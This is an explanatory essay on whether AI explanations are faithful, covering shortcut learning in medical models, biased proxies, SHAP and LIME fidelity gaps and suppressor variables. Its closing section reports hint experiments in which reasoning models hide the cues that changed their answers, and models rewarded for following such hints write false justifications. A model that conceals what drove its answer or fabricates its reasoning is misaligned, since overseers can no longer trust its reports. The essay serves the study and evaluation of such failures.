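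Whether the pattern is a mistake depends on what the model is used for. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the original model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to make treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die given the care they usually receive, while a doctor considering sending a patient home needs to know what would happen without that care.

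The statement "asthma lowers the risk" described the model accurately, although it is false and dangerous as medical advice. Its accuracy made it useful, because it gave the team a reason not to use the neural networks on patients. An explanation that left out the asthma effect because it made no medical sense would have hidden the danger. So an explanation can be wrong about the world and still support accountability, provided that it is faithful to the model and someone who knows the subject reads it.

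### X-rays from different hospitals

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported models that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken their positive images from one collection and negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a model with 408 positive images, gathered from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 negative images from a single US hospital. Any systematic difference between the two collections, even a medically irrelevant one, also separated positive from negative images. The researchers trained another model on positive and negative images from one region of Spain, which they expected to be a fairer test.

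Both models had an AUC above 0.99 on held-back images from their own collections. When DeGrave and colleagues tested each model on images from the other's collection, the AUCs fell to 0.70 and 0.76. Guessing scores 0.5, so the models lost about half or more of their advantage over guessing. Simpler models did no better.

DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps to find out what the models relied on. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the image, arrows left over from publication, and the small markers that label the left or right side of the body. Because saliency maps can mislead, the researchers tested the markers by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. The negative image's predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had so large an effect. The positive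 image's probability fell only from nearly 100% to about 99%, so the model must have also relied on other features of that image, whether medical or not.

Testing a model at an outside hospital would not catch every shortcut. If men were more likely than women to have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a model could do better at both by recognising a patient's sex. DeGrave and colleagues found that models could recognise sex in images from new hospitals, and concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of the disease.

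*Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018) shows how much a model can gain by recognising the hospital. On pooled images from two hospital systems with different rates of pneumonia, ranking each X-ray by its hospital system's rate alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A neural network trained on both systems reached 0.931 on the pooled images, but 0.805 and 0.733 within the individual systems, where recognising the system could not help. At an outside hospital, the network's AUC was 0.815.

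*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found the same problem in newer networks, which it tested on four public collections of X-rays. The best network trained on PadChest, a Spanish collection, scored 0.822 on images from that collection. The score is based on precision, the share of flagged images that really show the disease. For every type of network trained on PadChest, it fell by more than 0.5 on two other collections. Precision depends on how common a disease is, so some of the drop may reflect different disease rates rather than worse recognition.

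Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data before they train a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes programs that test whether a single irrelevant property can separate positive from negative images. Sharpness and contrast did so in COVIDx, a collection made by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. These results cover only those two properties, and the programs would not have detected the side markers that DeGrave and colleagues found by explaining a trained model.

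### Cost as a stand-in for illness

The side markers looked suspicious because they obviously have nothing to do with COVID-19. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a fault that would have looked reasonable in an explanation. US health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The researchers compared the algorithm's scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, which automatically enrolled patients who scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

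The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care, which the developers treated as a measure of need. But Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. To estimate the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold for automatic enrollment with sicker Black patients below it until the difference in illness disappeared. This raised the share of Black patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%.

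If a doctor had asked why a patient's score was so low, a faithful explanation might have been that the patient had few hospital visits and low costs in the previous year. Those sound like good evidence that someone is fairly healthy, so the doctor would have had no reason to object, and a more faithful explanation would not have helped.

The researchers found the fault by checking the scores against diagnoses and laboratory results and then comparing Black and white patients. Checking the scores against costs would only have shown how well the algorithm predicted cost, which was the wrong target. A plain statement that the algorithm predicted cost, the sort of documentation Selbst and Barocas want from developers, could have given an outsider a reason to make the comparison, but it could not have shown the size of the disparity.

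Nobody needed an explanation of an individual score to confirm or reduce the bias. The manufacturer confirmed it in data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost with health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

### Wrong labels

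Labels can also be plain mistakes. If the mistakes are random, explanations may suffer less than one would expect. Suppose the loan formula gives the true probability of repayment, and clerks entered the wrong outcome for a random 10% of past loans. Among borrowers who repay with probability $p$, the recorded rate of repayment is then

$$0.9p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.1 + 0.8p$$

With enough records, the lender's model would learn weights 80% as large as the true ones. For the woman with three late payments on file, income would contribute −0.144 instead of −0.18, and late payments −0.16 instead of −0.20. The order of the reasons would be the same, but some decisions would change because every score would move towards 0.5. An applicant who should have scored 0.38 would score 0.404, and the lender would approve the loan.

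Systematic mistakes are more harmful. Suppose 60% of borrowers without late payments repay their loans, and 50% of late payers do. If clerks recorded a fifth of the loans that late payers repaid as defaults, the late payers' recorded repayment rate would fall to 40%, and the apparent effect of paying late would double from 10 percentage points to 20. An accurate explanation of a model trained on these records would show the exaggerated effect, and it would look plausible because people expect late payers to default more often. Tests on held-back records would not reveal the fault either, since those records would contain the same mistakes.

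Explanations have helped researchers see how faulty training data affects models for software engineering. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Data Bugs on Deep Learning Models*, Shah, Rahman and Khomh (2024) compared models trained on faulty datasets with models trained on clean versions. The faults included wrong labels and class imbalance, where one outcome is much rarer than another. In earlier studies they cite, for example, only 5% to 26% of files contained defects. Using Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an input that contribute most to a network's output, they found that models trained on imbalanced data focused on irrelevant parts of the input. For models that look for security flaws in code, they examined attention weights, which show how much importance a network assigns to each part of its input. They concluded that faulty data made these models worse at understanding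 code.

Shah and colleagues knew which datasets were faulty and had clean ones for comparison. A developer with only one dataset would have to recognise the highlighted pieces as irrelevant without that help. The study also focused on how faulty data affect training and did not measure whether the explanations were faithful.

### Groups that explanations fit less well

An explanation method can be faithful on average but much less so for some groups of people. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each of four datasets and explained their predictions with several methods. They measured fidelity mainly as the share of cases in which the explanation's simple model made the same prediction as the black box. The table shows the results for LIME, in percentage points. The shortfall is how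 far fidelity for the group with the lowest fidelity fell below the overall average, and the gap is the average difference in fidelity between groups.

| Prediction | Groups | Shortfall, logistic regression | Gap, logistic regression | Shortfall, neural network | Gap, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 0.8 | 2.4 | 6.9 | 20.6 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race (five groups) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 21.4 | 12.2 |
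| Death in intensive care | Sex | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending | Race (two groups) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The large gaps come from two of the four datasets and only from neural networks. Balagopalan and colleagues think logistic regression may be easier for LIME to explain because both are linear. They also tested simple models that imitate a black box across all cases. These fell short by up to 13.5 points for the worst-served group, again on the bar exam data.

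SHAP had no gaps between groups when it used all the features, because its contributions always add up to the model's output for each person. The individual contributions may still be less informative for some groups than for others. When Balagopalan and colleagues restricted the explanations to fewer features, SHAP also had gaps, and LIME's gaps grew.

Unequal fidelity can mislead an auditor who sees only the explanations. Let $D_B$ be the difference between two groups' approval rates under the black box, and $D_E$ the difference under the simple model that imitates it. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that

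$$D_E - D_B = \bar{\epsilon}_1 - \bar{\epsilon}_0$$

where $\bar{\epsilon}_1$ and $\bar{\epsilon}_0$ are the imitation's average errors for the two groups. Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, while the imitation approves 55% and 45%. The errors are −5 and +5 points, so the auditor would see a difference of 10 points instead of 20. If there were as many women as men, the errors would cancel out and the overall approval rate would be exactly right.

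Too little data about a group only partly explains the gaps between groups. The worst-served group was not always the smallest, and gaps remained when the black boxes were trained on equal numbers of people from each group. Retraining LIME with more weight on the cases it had got wrong narrowed the gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets, but gaps of one or two points could remain. Balancing the groups when training decision trees to imitate the black boxes did not help on most datasets, and in one case it substantially widened the gap.

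Rare outcomes can hide gaps as well. In another test on the intensive care data, Balagopalan and colleagues used only ten features that carried little information about sex. Gaps in agreement fell to 0.6 points or less, but gaps in AUC of up to 6.6 points remained, which an auditor who checked only agreement would have missed. The black box predicted death for only about 3% of patients, so an explanation that predicted survival for everybody would have agreed with it about 97% of the time.

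Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, review more than 300 publications. They trace unequal explanations to how data represent different groups, mismatches between explanation methods and models, and differences in how easily people can act on the explanations. They describe two loan applicants who differ only in their protected group. The lender approves both, but its model penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more for income. Comparing approval rates would not reveal this difference.

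Popoola and Sheppard argue that no post-hoc method can certify that a model treats groups alike in its reasoning, because it is difficult to learn about causes from observed data alone. Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe a test that changes the recorded group and reruns the model. This would still reveal direct use of the recorded group, but it would miss the use of a stand-in such as a postcode. Detecting stand-ins requires assumptions about causes.

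### The choice of reference data

Changing the reference data can change an explanation without affecting the model or its decision. In the loan example, comparing the woman with applicants who earn as little as she does changed income's contribution from −0.18 to zero. The table shows two other references a lender might choose.

| Reference | Average income | Average late payments | Average score | Contribution of income | Contribution of late payments |
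|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 30 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.18 | −0.20 |
| Applicants with similar incomes | 24 | 1 | 0.32 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Approved applicants | 40 | 0.5 | 0.85 | −0.48 | −0.25 |
| A record filled with zeros | 0 | 0 | −0.30 | +0.72 | −0.30 |

All four explanations are faithful, and the contributions in each add up to 0.12. The main reason for the refusal is late payments when the lender compares her with all applicants, but income when it compares her with approved ones. The record of zeros matches no applicant, and comparing her with it makes her low income count heavily in her favour.

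Zeros are nevertheless a common choice. Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) point out in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* that a zero may reasonably represent missing information in an image, where it means a black pixel, but not in a categorical feature coded 0 to 3, where it is one of the categories. They compared six kinds of reference on five datasets, using two versions of SHAP and two other attribution methods. For each combination, they replaced the features that had the highest attributions with random noise and measured how much the model's predictions worsened. A large drop in performance suggests that the attributions had identified features the model needed.

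The choice of reference made a large difference, and no single one was best everywhere. Averages from a sample of the training data usually did well. Values drawn evenly from each feature's whole range and the record most unlike the case being explained often did little better than chance. Haug and colleagues suggest that references work better when they resemble real data. However, constant references such as zeros also did well in many tests, even though they can be meaningless to a reader. The test shows whether attributions pick out features that matter to the model, but it cannot show which comparison an applicant needs. Haug and colleagues acknowledge that it also does not account for interactions between features.

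Other explanations are less sensitive to the choice of reference data. DeGrave and colleagues made their saliency maps by comparing each X-ray with COVID-negative images from the training data. When they used images from the outside dataset instead, the maps looked similar.

The size of the reference sample matters too, because a small sample may be unrepresentative by chance. For a linear model with independent features, the standard error of a contribution is

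$$\frac{|w|\,s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $w$ is the feature's weight, $s$ its standard deviation among applicants and $n$ the number of people in the sample. Suppose the standard deviation is 15 for income and 1.5 for late payments. With 100 reference applicants, the standard errors are 0.045 and 0.015, while the woman's two contributions differ by only 0.02. In about a third of such samples, income would appear to be the main reason for her refusal instead of late payments. With 1,000 applicants this would happen about 9% of the time. A lender that kept using the same small sample would get the same answer every time, so repeating the calculation would not reveal the problem.

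A lender could also choose the reference group to conceal a feature's effect. Suppose its model took 0.10 off every woman's score. If the reference group contained equal numbers of men and women, SHAP would give sex a contribution of −0.05 for each woman. If the lender compared women only with other women, the contribution would be zero, and the explanation would still be faithful for that comparison. A regulator would have to know the reference group to interpret the zero. Changing the recorded sex and running the model again would reveal the full 0.10 without any reference data.

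## Tests in which the right explanation is known in advance

A regulator who changes one entry in an application and reruns the model learns exactly how that change affected the result. Checking a whole explanation is harder because it requires knowing how the model used every feature, and a regulator who knew that wouldn't need the explanation. Human judgement can't replace this knowledge, because people can mark the words in a text that support a conclusion, but the model may have relied on other words. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that methods with good scores on tests of the model often miss the words that people marked. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compares explanations across models that perform about equally well. This doesn't require knowing the right explanation, but it tests whether models and explanations are consistent, not whether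 the explanations are correct.

Most researchers either estimate fidelity indirectly, by removing features and recording how the output changes, or build a test case so that they know the right explanation in advance.

### Measures that can disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, analyse eight published measures of fidelity and prove that three of them can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Let $s(x)$ be the model's support for its decision about a person with features $x$, such as the predicted probability of default when a lender refuses a loan. Infidelity applies to a list of numbers $\phi$, one per feature, that predicts how the support changes when the features change:

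$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here $I$ is a random set of amounts to subtract from the features, $\phi^\top I$ is the predicted drop in support, and the inner bracket is the actual drop. Lower values are better. The weights of a linear formula predict every drop exactly, so their infidelity is zero.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness apply to a short list of reasons, $R$:

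$$\text{SUFF} = s(x) - s(x^{R}), \qquad \text{COMP} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

The input $x^{R}$ keeps only the features in $R$, while $x^{\setminus R}$ keeps only the others. A good explanation has a low sufficiency score, which means that the features in $R$ are enough to support the decision, and a high comprehensiveness score, which means that the decision loses support without them.

Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has a low income or has paid late, and an applicant has both problems. A letter that names only her income gets a perfect score for sufficiency, since a low income is enough for refusal, but the worst possible score for comprehensiveness, since the lender would still refuse her for paying late. If the lender refused only people with both problems, the same letter would score badly on sufficiency and well on comprehensiveness.

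Shanklin and colleagues' proof uses a model whose support is 20 when four features are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the support by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table shows three explanations of this model, each the best on one measure.

| Attributions | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
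| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The explanation in the top row matches the four individual drops exactly, so its infidelity is zero. But when only features 1 and 2 are left, the support is only 1, so they are worth little without the others. The example proves that such reversals are possible, but not that they are common in real models.

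Shanklin and colleagues argue that no single measure is correct, because what "faithful" means depends on how the explanation is read. A list of reasons could mean that the decision depends on the listed features, or that those features are enough to produce it. They want evaluators to choose a reading that fits the explanation's purpose and to defend the choice. Otherwise developers can pick whichever measure favours their method, a danger that Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) also mention in *Explainable AI needs formalization*.

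Measured fidelity also depends on who the applicants are. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, calculate how often other people to whom a reason applies get the same decision. Suppose the lender with the invented loan formula tells the woman that it refused her because of three late payments. Applicants with three late payments need an income of about 33,400 to be approved. In a town where 90% of them earn less than that, 90% are refused, so the fidelity of the explanation is 90%. In a richer town where only 40% earn less, the same explanation of the same model has a fidelity of 40%. A lender would therefore have to measure fidelity again whenever its mix of applicants changed.

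### Choosing the reasons for a credit refusal

Shanklin and colleagues apply their analysis to US adverse action notices. The official interpretation of the regulation behind these notices requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" but does not prescribe a method for selecting them.

Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons listed in a notice to a declined credit applicant, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. The procedure groups related features into factors and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It then uses a version of Shapley values to divide the difference between the two scores among the factors, and the notice names the factors with the largest shares.

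The bank's researchers illustrated the procedure with a strong reference profile, set at the 75th percentile of every feature in the favourable direction. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the approval threshold, because applicants need to know where they fell short of qualifying. That still leaves more than one possible profile, and the choice can change the explanation. In the invented loan formula, an applicant with an income of 30 and two late payments and an applicant with an income of about 23.3 and no late payments both score exactly 0.40. Compared with the higher earner, the woman's main problem is her income (−0.18, against −0.10 for late payments). Compared with the applicant who never paid late, her only problem is her late payments (−0.30), and her income counts slightly in her favour.

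How the procedure divides joint effects also matters. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. A record of missed payments adds 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with two reasons names the missed payments and the inquiries. If the figure for credit use were wrong, correcting it would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors, but the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

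Lenders could instead rank factors by the effect of changing each one alone, but that can fail too. If either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty and the applicant has both, fixing only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues offer no replacement rule. They conclude that a lender using Shapley values must justify dividing joint effects this way, given that the notice is meant to help people find errors and improve their applications.

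### Unnatural inputs

The measures above, like LIME and SHAP, require removing features. Software usually replaces a removed feature with a placeholder, such as a black square in an image, so the model receives an input unlike anything in its training data. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan in which a network correctly detected a tumour. Blacking out other parts of the scan, with the tumour still visible, changed the network's answer to "healthy". An attribution method would count this change as evidence that the hidden parts had supported the diagnosis.

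To measure this bias, Sridhar and colleagues compare how often the model gives each answer before and after random blanking:

$$\sum_c q_c \log \frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of complete inputs that get answer $c$, and $q_c$ is the share of blanked inputs that get that answer. The sum is zero if the two shares are the same for every answer. If a network found tumours in 50% of complete scans but only 10% of blanked ones, the sum would be about 0.37.

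Their correction, MCal, adjusts the network's outputs without changing the network itself. They blank random parts of many inputs and record the network's raw scores $z$ for the possible answers. They then fit an adjustment, $Wz + b$, that makes the answer for each blanked input match the network's answer for the complete input as closely as possible. With two possible answers, the adjustment has six numbers to fit, and the fitting problem has no false optimum where the software could get stuck. Because the bias grows with the amount of blanking, they recommend a separate adjustment for each level of blanking.

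On eight medical datasets of images, text and tables, MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining the model on blanked inputs did. Built-in support for missing values did not always help, and XGBoost's version made the bias worse on two of the three tabular datasets.

Whether MCal makes explanations more accurate is less certain. Sridhar and colleagues report that LIME and SHAP got better sufficiency scores on brain scans after the correction. But sufficiency scores are higher when a model keeps its original answer after most of the input is removed, and MCal trains the adjusted model to do that. The scores could therefore improve even if the ranking of features did not. The explanations also describe the adjusted model, so a hospital would have to use that model for its diagnoses too.

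Another test, remove-and-retrain, deletes the features that an explanation ranks highest from the training data and trains a new model on the rest. Because the new model has been trained without those features, a large loss of accuracy suggests that they contained information missing from the remaining data. However, the test can give a correct explanation a low score. Suppose a lender's records contain both annual and monthly income, and its model uses only the annual figure. A faithful explanation would name annual income, but a model retrained without it would use the monthly figure and predict just as well. Because the test measures what information the data contain, it does not reliably show which features the original model used, which is what a refused applicant needs to know.

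### Randomised models

An explanation of a model should at least depend on the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether saliency maps do, by replacing the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer, and comparing the maps before and after. Randomising the weights destroys what the network has learned, so its maps should change.

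Maps from simple gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the researchers randomised the network's layers. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced almost the same maps however many layers were randomised. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. In a related test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. The networks fitted more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the network had not learned to recognise digits.

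A method that passes this test may still be wrong. One that reversed the sign of every SHAP value would pass, because its output would change with the weights, but the woman's letter would list her late payments as points in her favour. The test is more useful for ruling methods out. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that a method can meet several requirements for stability by always returning the same random list of numbers. That method would fail this test, because its list would not change when the weights were randomised.

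Whether a method passes can depend on how researchers compare the maps. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomised all the weights of an image model and explained 28 images with RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image. By one common measure, cosine similarity, the maps before and after were almost identical (0.999 out of 1). But the rankings of the image regions were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.08. The top tenth of regions overlapped by 9.6%, about as much as in two random rankings. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) uses the absolute value of the correlation, so a map with every sign reversed would count as unchanged.

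A method can also fail a test because of the images used. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A network with random weights may respond to the digit, and a trained network should too, so a correct method could produce similar maps for both. They designed tasks in which the right map for a trained network would differ from what an untrained network responds to. In one, each image showed two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both objects for the untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed a test it had failed in experiments by Adebayo and colleagues. But the evidence is mainly example maps, and Adebayo and colleagues had warned against judging maps by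 eye.

### Planted cues

Researchers can also plant a pattern in the training data, confirm that the model relies on it and see whether the explanation reveals it. In text, the pattern may be a word that always accompanies one label. In language models, researchers can plant a goal. *Hide and Seek* (2026) varies the strength of the pattern by adding a coloured block, with a different colour for each class, to between 0% and 100% of the training images. It trains a separate classifier at each of 11 levels. As the share rises, the classifiers rely more on the block and do worse on images without it, so a good explanation method should give less importance to the real content of the images.

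Explanations can miss a planted cue when it is absent from the case they explain. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a patch to training images of sheep, and the network learned to recognise sheep by the patch. When Grad-CAM was applied to a misclassified test image that had no patch, it mainly highlighted the sheep. A method that searches for the most influential training examples found the sheep with patches. Someone investigating a wrong decision may therefore need access to the training data as well as an explanation.

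Counterfactuals can reveal such a cue by adding it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) shows a counterfactual meant to make an unsmiling face smile. It left the mouth unchanged and made a watermark more visible, which suggested that the model might be using the watermark to detect smiles.

A tester who plants a cue knows what to look for, but a developer with a real dataset has to recognise a suspicious feature first and then check it. *UNMASK* (2026) does this using real examples that contain the cue but for which the usual label is wrong. For the newsgroup program that relied on the word "Posting", these would be Christian posts containing the word. If the program labelled them atheist significantly more often than posts without the word, that would be evidence that it relied on "Posting". The method then checks the remaining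 suspicious features by altering texts. But it needs enough examples that break the pattern, and the newsgroup data contained very few.

### Data generated by a known rule

Researchers can also generate the whole dataset from a rule instead of planting a single cue. In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025) made 24 datasets with two features each. The outcome depended on both features in half of the datasets and only on $x_1$ in the other half. The researchers varied the correlation between the features (0, 0.1, 0.9 or 1) and the share of labels inverted at random (0%, 25% or 50%). They trained decision trees and random forests on the data and compared six explanation methods, including LIME and three versions of SHAP.

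No method matched the expected answers on average. LIME and a similar method gave too much importance to irrelevant features, so Ayad and colleagues advise against using them when a dataset may contain such features. A method that follows the path of a case through each tree was the most sensitive to wrong labels.

The expected answers are questionable when the features are correlated. When only $x_1$ determined the outcome, Ayad and colleagues set the expected importance of $x_1$ to 1 and that of $x_2$ to the correlation between the two features, such as 0.9. But the decision tree trained on one dataset with a correlation of 0.9 used only $x_1$, so an explanation that correctly gave $x_2$ zero importance would have counted as wrong. The random forest trained on the same data did use $x_2$, which accounted for 39% of its total feature importance. The finding about LIME is most convincing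 for the datasets without correlation, where the expected importance of an irrelevant feature is zero.

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the rule behind the data from what a model learned from them. It tests explanations against the model's behaviour, even if the model relies on a misleading correlation. It uses artificial data because researchers can remove features from them without creating unnatural inputs. Haufe and colleagues describe a more realistic approach, in which researchers add artificial lesions to real brain scans. They caution that data with known answers can expose a method's failures but only partially validate it, because no set of tests covers every real situation.

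### A feature that matters only to the model

An explanation can describe a perfect model correctly and still mislead people about the world, even if the data contain no errors. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, show this with an outcome that is either 1 or −1, which they call the signal. One feature mixes the signal with noise, and the other measures only the noise:

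$$x_1 = \text{signal} + \text{noise}, \qquad x_2 = \text{noise}$$

The noise is unrelated to the outcome, so $x_2$ alone can't predict the outcome. But the model $x_1 - x_2$ predicts it perfectly, because the noise cancels out. A feature like $x_2$, which is unrelated to the outcome but improves predictions by removing noise from another feature, is called a suppressor variable.

If a person's signal is 1 and their noise is 2, then $x_1 = 3$, $x_2 = 2$ and the model's output is 1. Both features average zero, so interventional SHAP gives contributions of 3 and −2. These are faithful to the model, since replacing $x_2$ with its average would change the output from 1 to 3. Measures that remove features would also show that $x_2$ matters, because the model predicts worse without it. But it would be wrong to conclude that a high $x_2$ makes the outcome less likely.

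The equivalent in lending might be a model that predicts repayment from regular salary. Suppose the lender's income figure includes one-off bonuses, which the lender also records separately, and that bonuses are unrelated to salary or repayment. The best model would subtract the bonus from the income, so a faithful explanation would show the bonus counting against the applicant, even though people with bonuses are no more likely to default. Haufe and colleagues make a similar point about race and sex. A model that gives weight to a protected characteristic may be using it to make predictions or to remove its influence from another feature, and the attribution does not show which.

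Other explanations have the same problem. LIME would recover the weights 1 and −1. The closest counterfactual that brings the person's output down to zero changes both features equally, to 2.5 each, although changing $x_2$ in the world would have no effect on the outcome. Even observational SHAP, which follows the correlations in the data, gives credit to $x_2$. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the expected output is about 0.64 once $x_1 = 3$ is known, and 0 if only $x_2$ is known. The contributions are therefore

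$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(0.64 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 0) \approx 0.82, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 0.64) \approx 0.18$$

Publishing a simple model would not solve the problem either. A reader who doesn't know how the features arose could misunderstand the minus sign even in $x_1 - x_2$, which is as interpretable as a model can be.

Wilming and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. This definition can be challenged because $x_2$ carries information once $x_1$ is known: two people with the same $x_1$ and different values of $x_2$ can have different outcomes. Giving credit to $x_2$, as SHAP does, is therefore not an error, but that credit does not mean that $x_2$ alone is related to the outcome.

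Some methods do give $x_2$ zero. One of them, Pattern, calculates the covariance between each feature and the model's output, which in the example is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. Such an explanation would be more useful to a researcher looking for signs of the outcome, but less useful to someone disputing a record. If the lender had recorded a bonus that the applicant never received, the false entry would have lowered her score, and an explanation that gave the bonus zero would have hidden that effect.

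Nobody knows how often suppressors distort explanations in practice. Haufe and colleagues say suppressors are widespread, and give the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a model may need age to judge whether a reading is unusual. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) is more cautious, saying that the effect is hard to estimate and may vary considerably between fields. It also warns that a doctor may reject a good model after seeing that it uses a feature unrelated to the disease.

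### From the model to the world

Testing an explanation against the world requires evidence that did not come from the model. The easiest evidence to get is data from elsewhere. If late payments predict default at one lender but not at others, the pattern may come from how that lender keeps its records. But misleading patterns can hold in several places, as DeGrave and colleagues found when they tested X-ray models at outside hospitals. A suppressor would also pass this test wherever the same noise affected the same measurements.

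An experiment can show whether changing a feature changes the outcome. A lender could offer automatic payments to a random half of its new borrowers to reduce late payments, then compare the default rates of the two halves. If late payments were only a sign of money trouble, reducing them might not change the default rate. The lender could still use late payments to predict default, but it could not honestly tell applicants that paying on time would make them safer borrowers. Haufe and colleagues make the same distinction in medicine, where treating a symptom may change a model's prediction without curing the disease. They add that data collected without experiments generally cannot reveal all the causal relationships needed to advise people on what to change.

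Researchers can also write down a prediction that follows from an explanation, then check it on new cases. If the loan formula gives the true probability of repayment, two extra late payments should lower the repayment rate by 20 percentage points at any income. Among borrowers who earn 40,000, 80% of those with one late payment should repay, compared with 60% of those with three. The lender approves both groups, so it can check these rates. At the woman's income of 24,000, the predicted rates are 32% and 12%, and the lender refuses everyone in both groups. It can't find out whether the formula is right about people like her unless it lends to some of them.

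## Experiments on the explanations that language models give

A lender that used a large language model instead of a scoring formula would not need SHAP or LIME to get a list of reasons, because the model could write one. Developers train these models on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train them further to give answers that people or automatic graders score highly. A sentence such as "we declined the application because the applicant's income is low" is therefore another output learned from data. Text about loans often contains reasons like this, so a model could produce the sentence, and persuade readers with it, even if income had no effect on the decision. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) separates an explanation's faithfulness, meaning how accurately it describes the way the model reached its decision, from its plausibility,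 meaning how coherent it seems to people, and from its usefulness.

Explanations of a language model's decision come from three sources. The model may write out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought. It may also give reasons after it has answered, when someone asks for them. Finally, researchers may examine the model's internal activity.

### Reasoning written before the answer

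A model generates its answer with the written reasoning already in its input, so the reasoning can affect the answer. But other things can affect it too, and the reasoning may leave them out. Researchers test for such omissions by adding a hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 498 multiple-choice questions and 12 reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. The experiment had four steps:

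1. The model answers a question without a hint.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that favours a wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes that option is correct.
3. If the answer changes to the hinted option, Young counts the hint as having influenced it.
4. Another language model reads the reasoning and judges whether it acknowledges relying on the hint.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to prompts and found that the cues changed models' answers without appearing in the written reasoning. Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models in 2025. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Anthropic's researchers also rewarded models during training for following hints to wrong answers. Young reports that these models then mentioned the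 hints in their reasoning less than 2% of the time, and Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that they often wrote false justifications instead.

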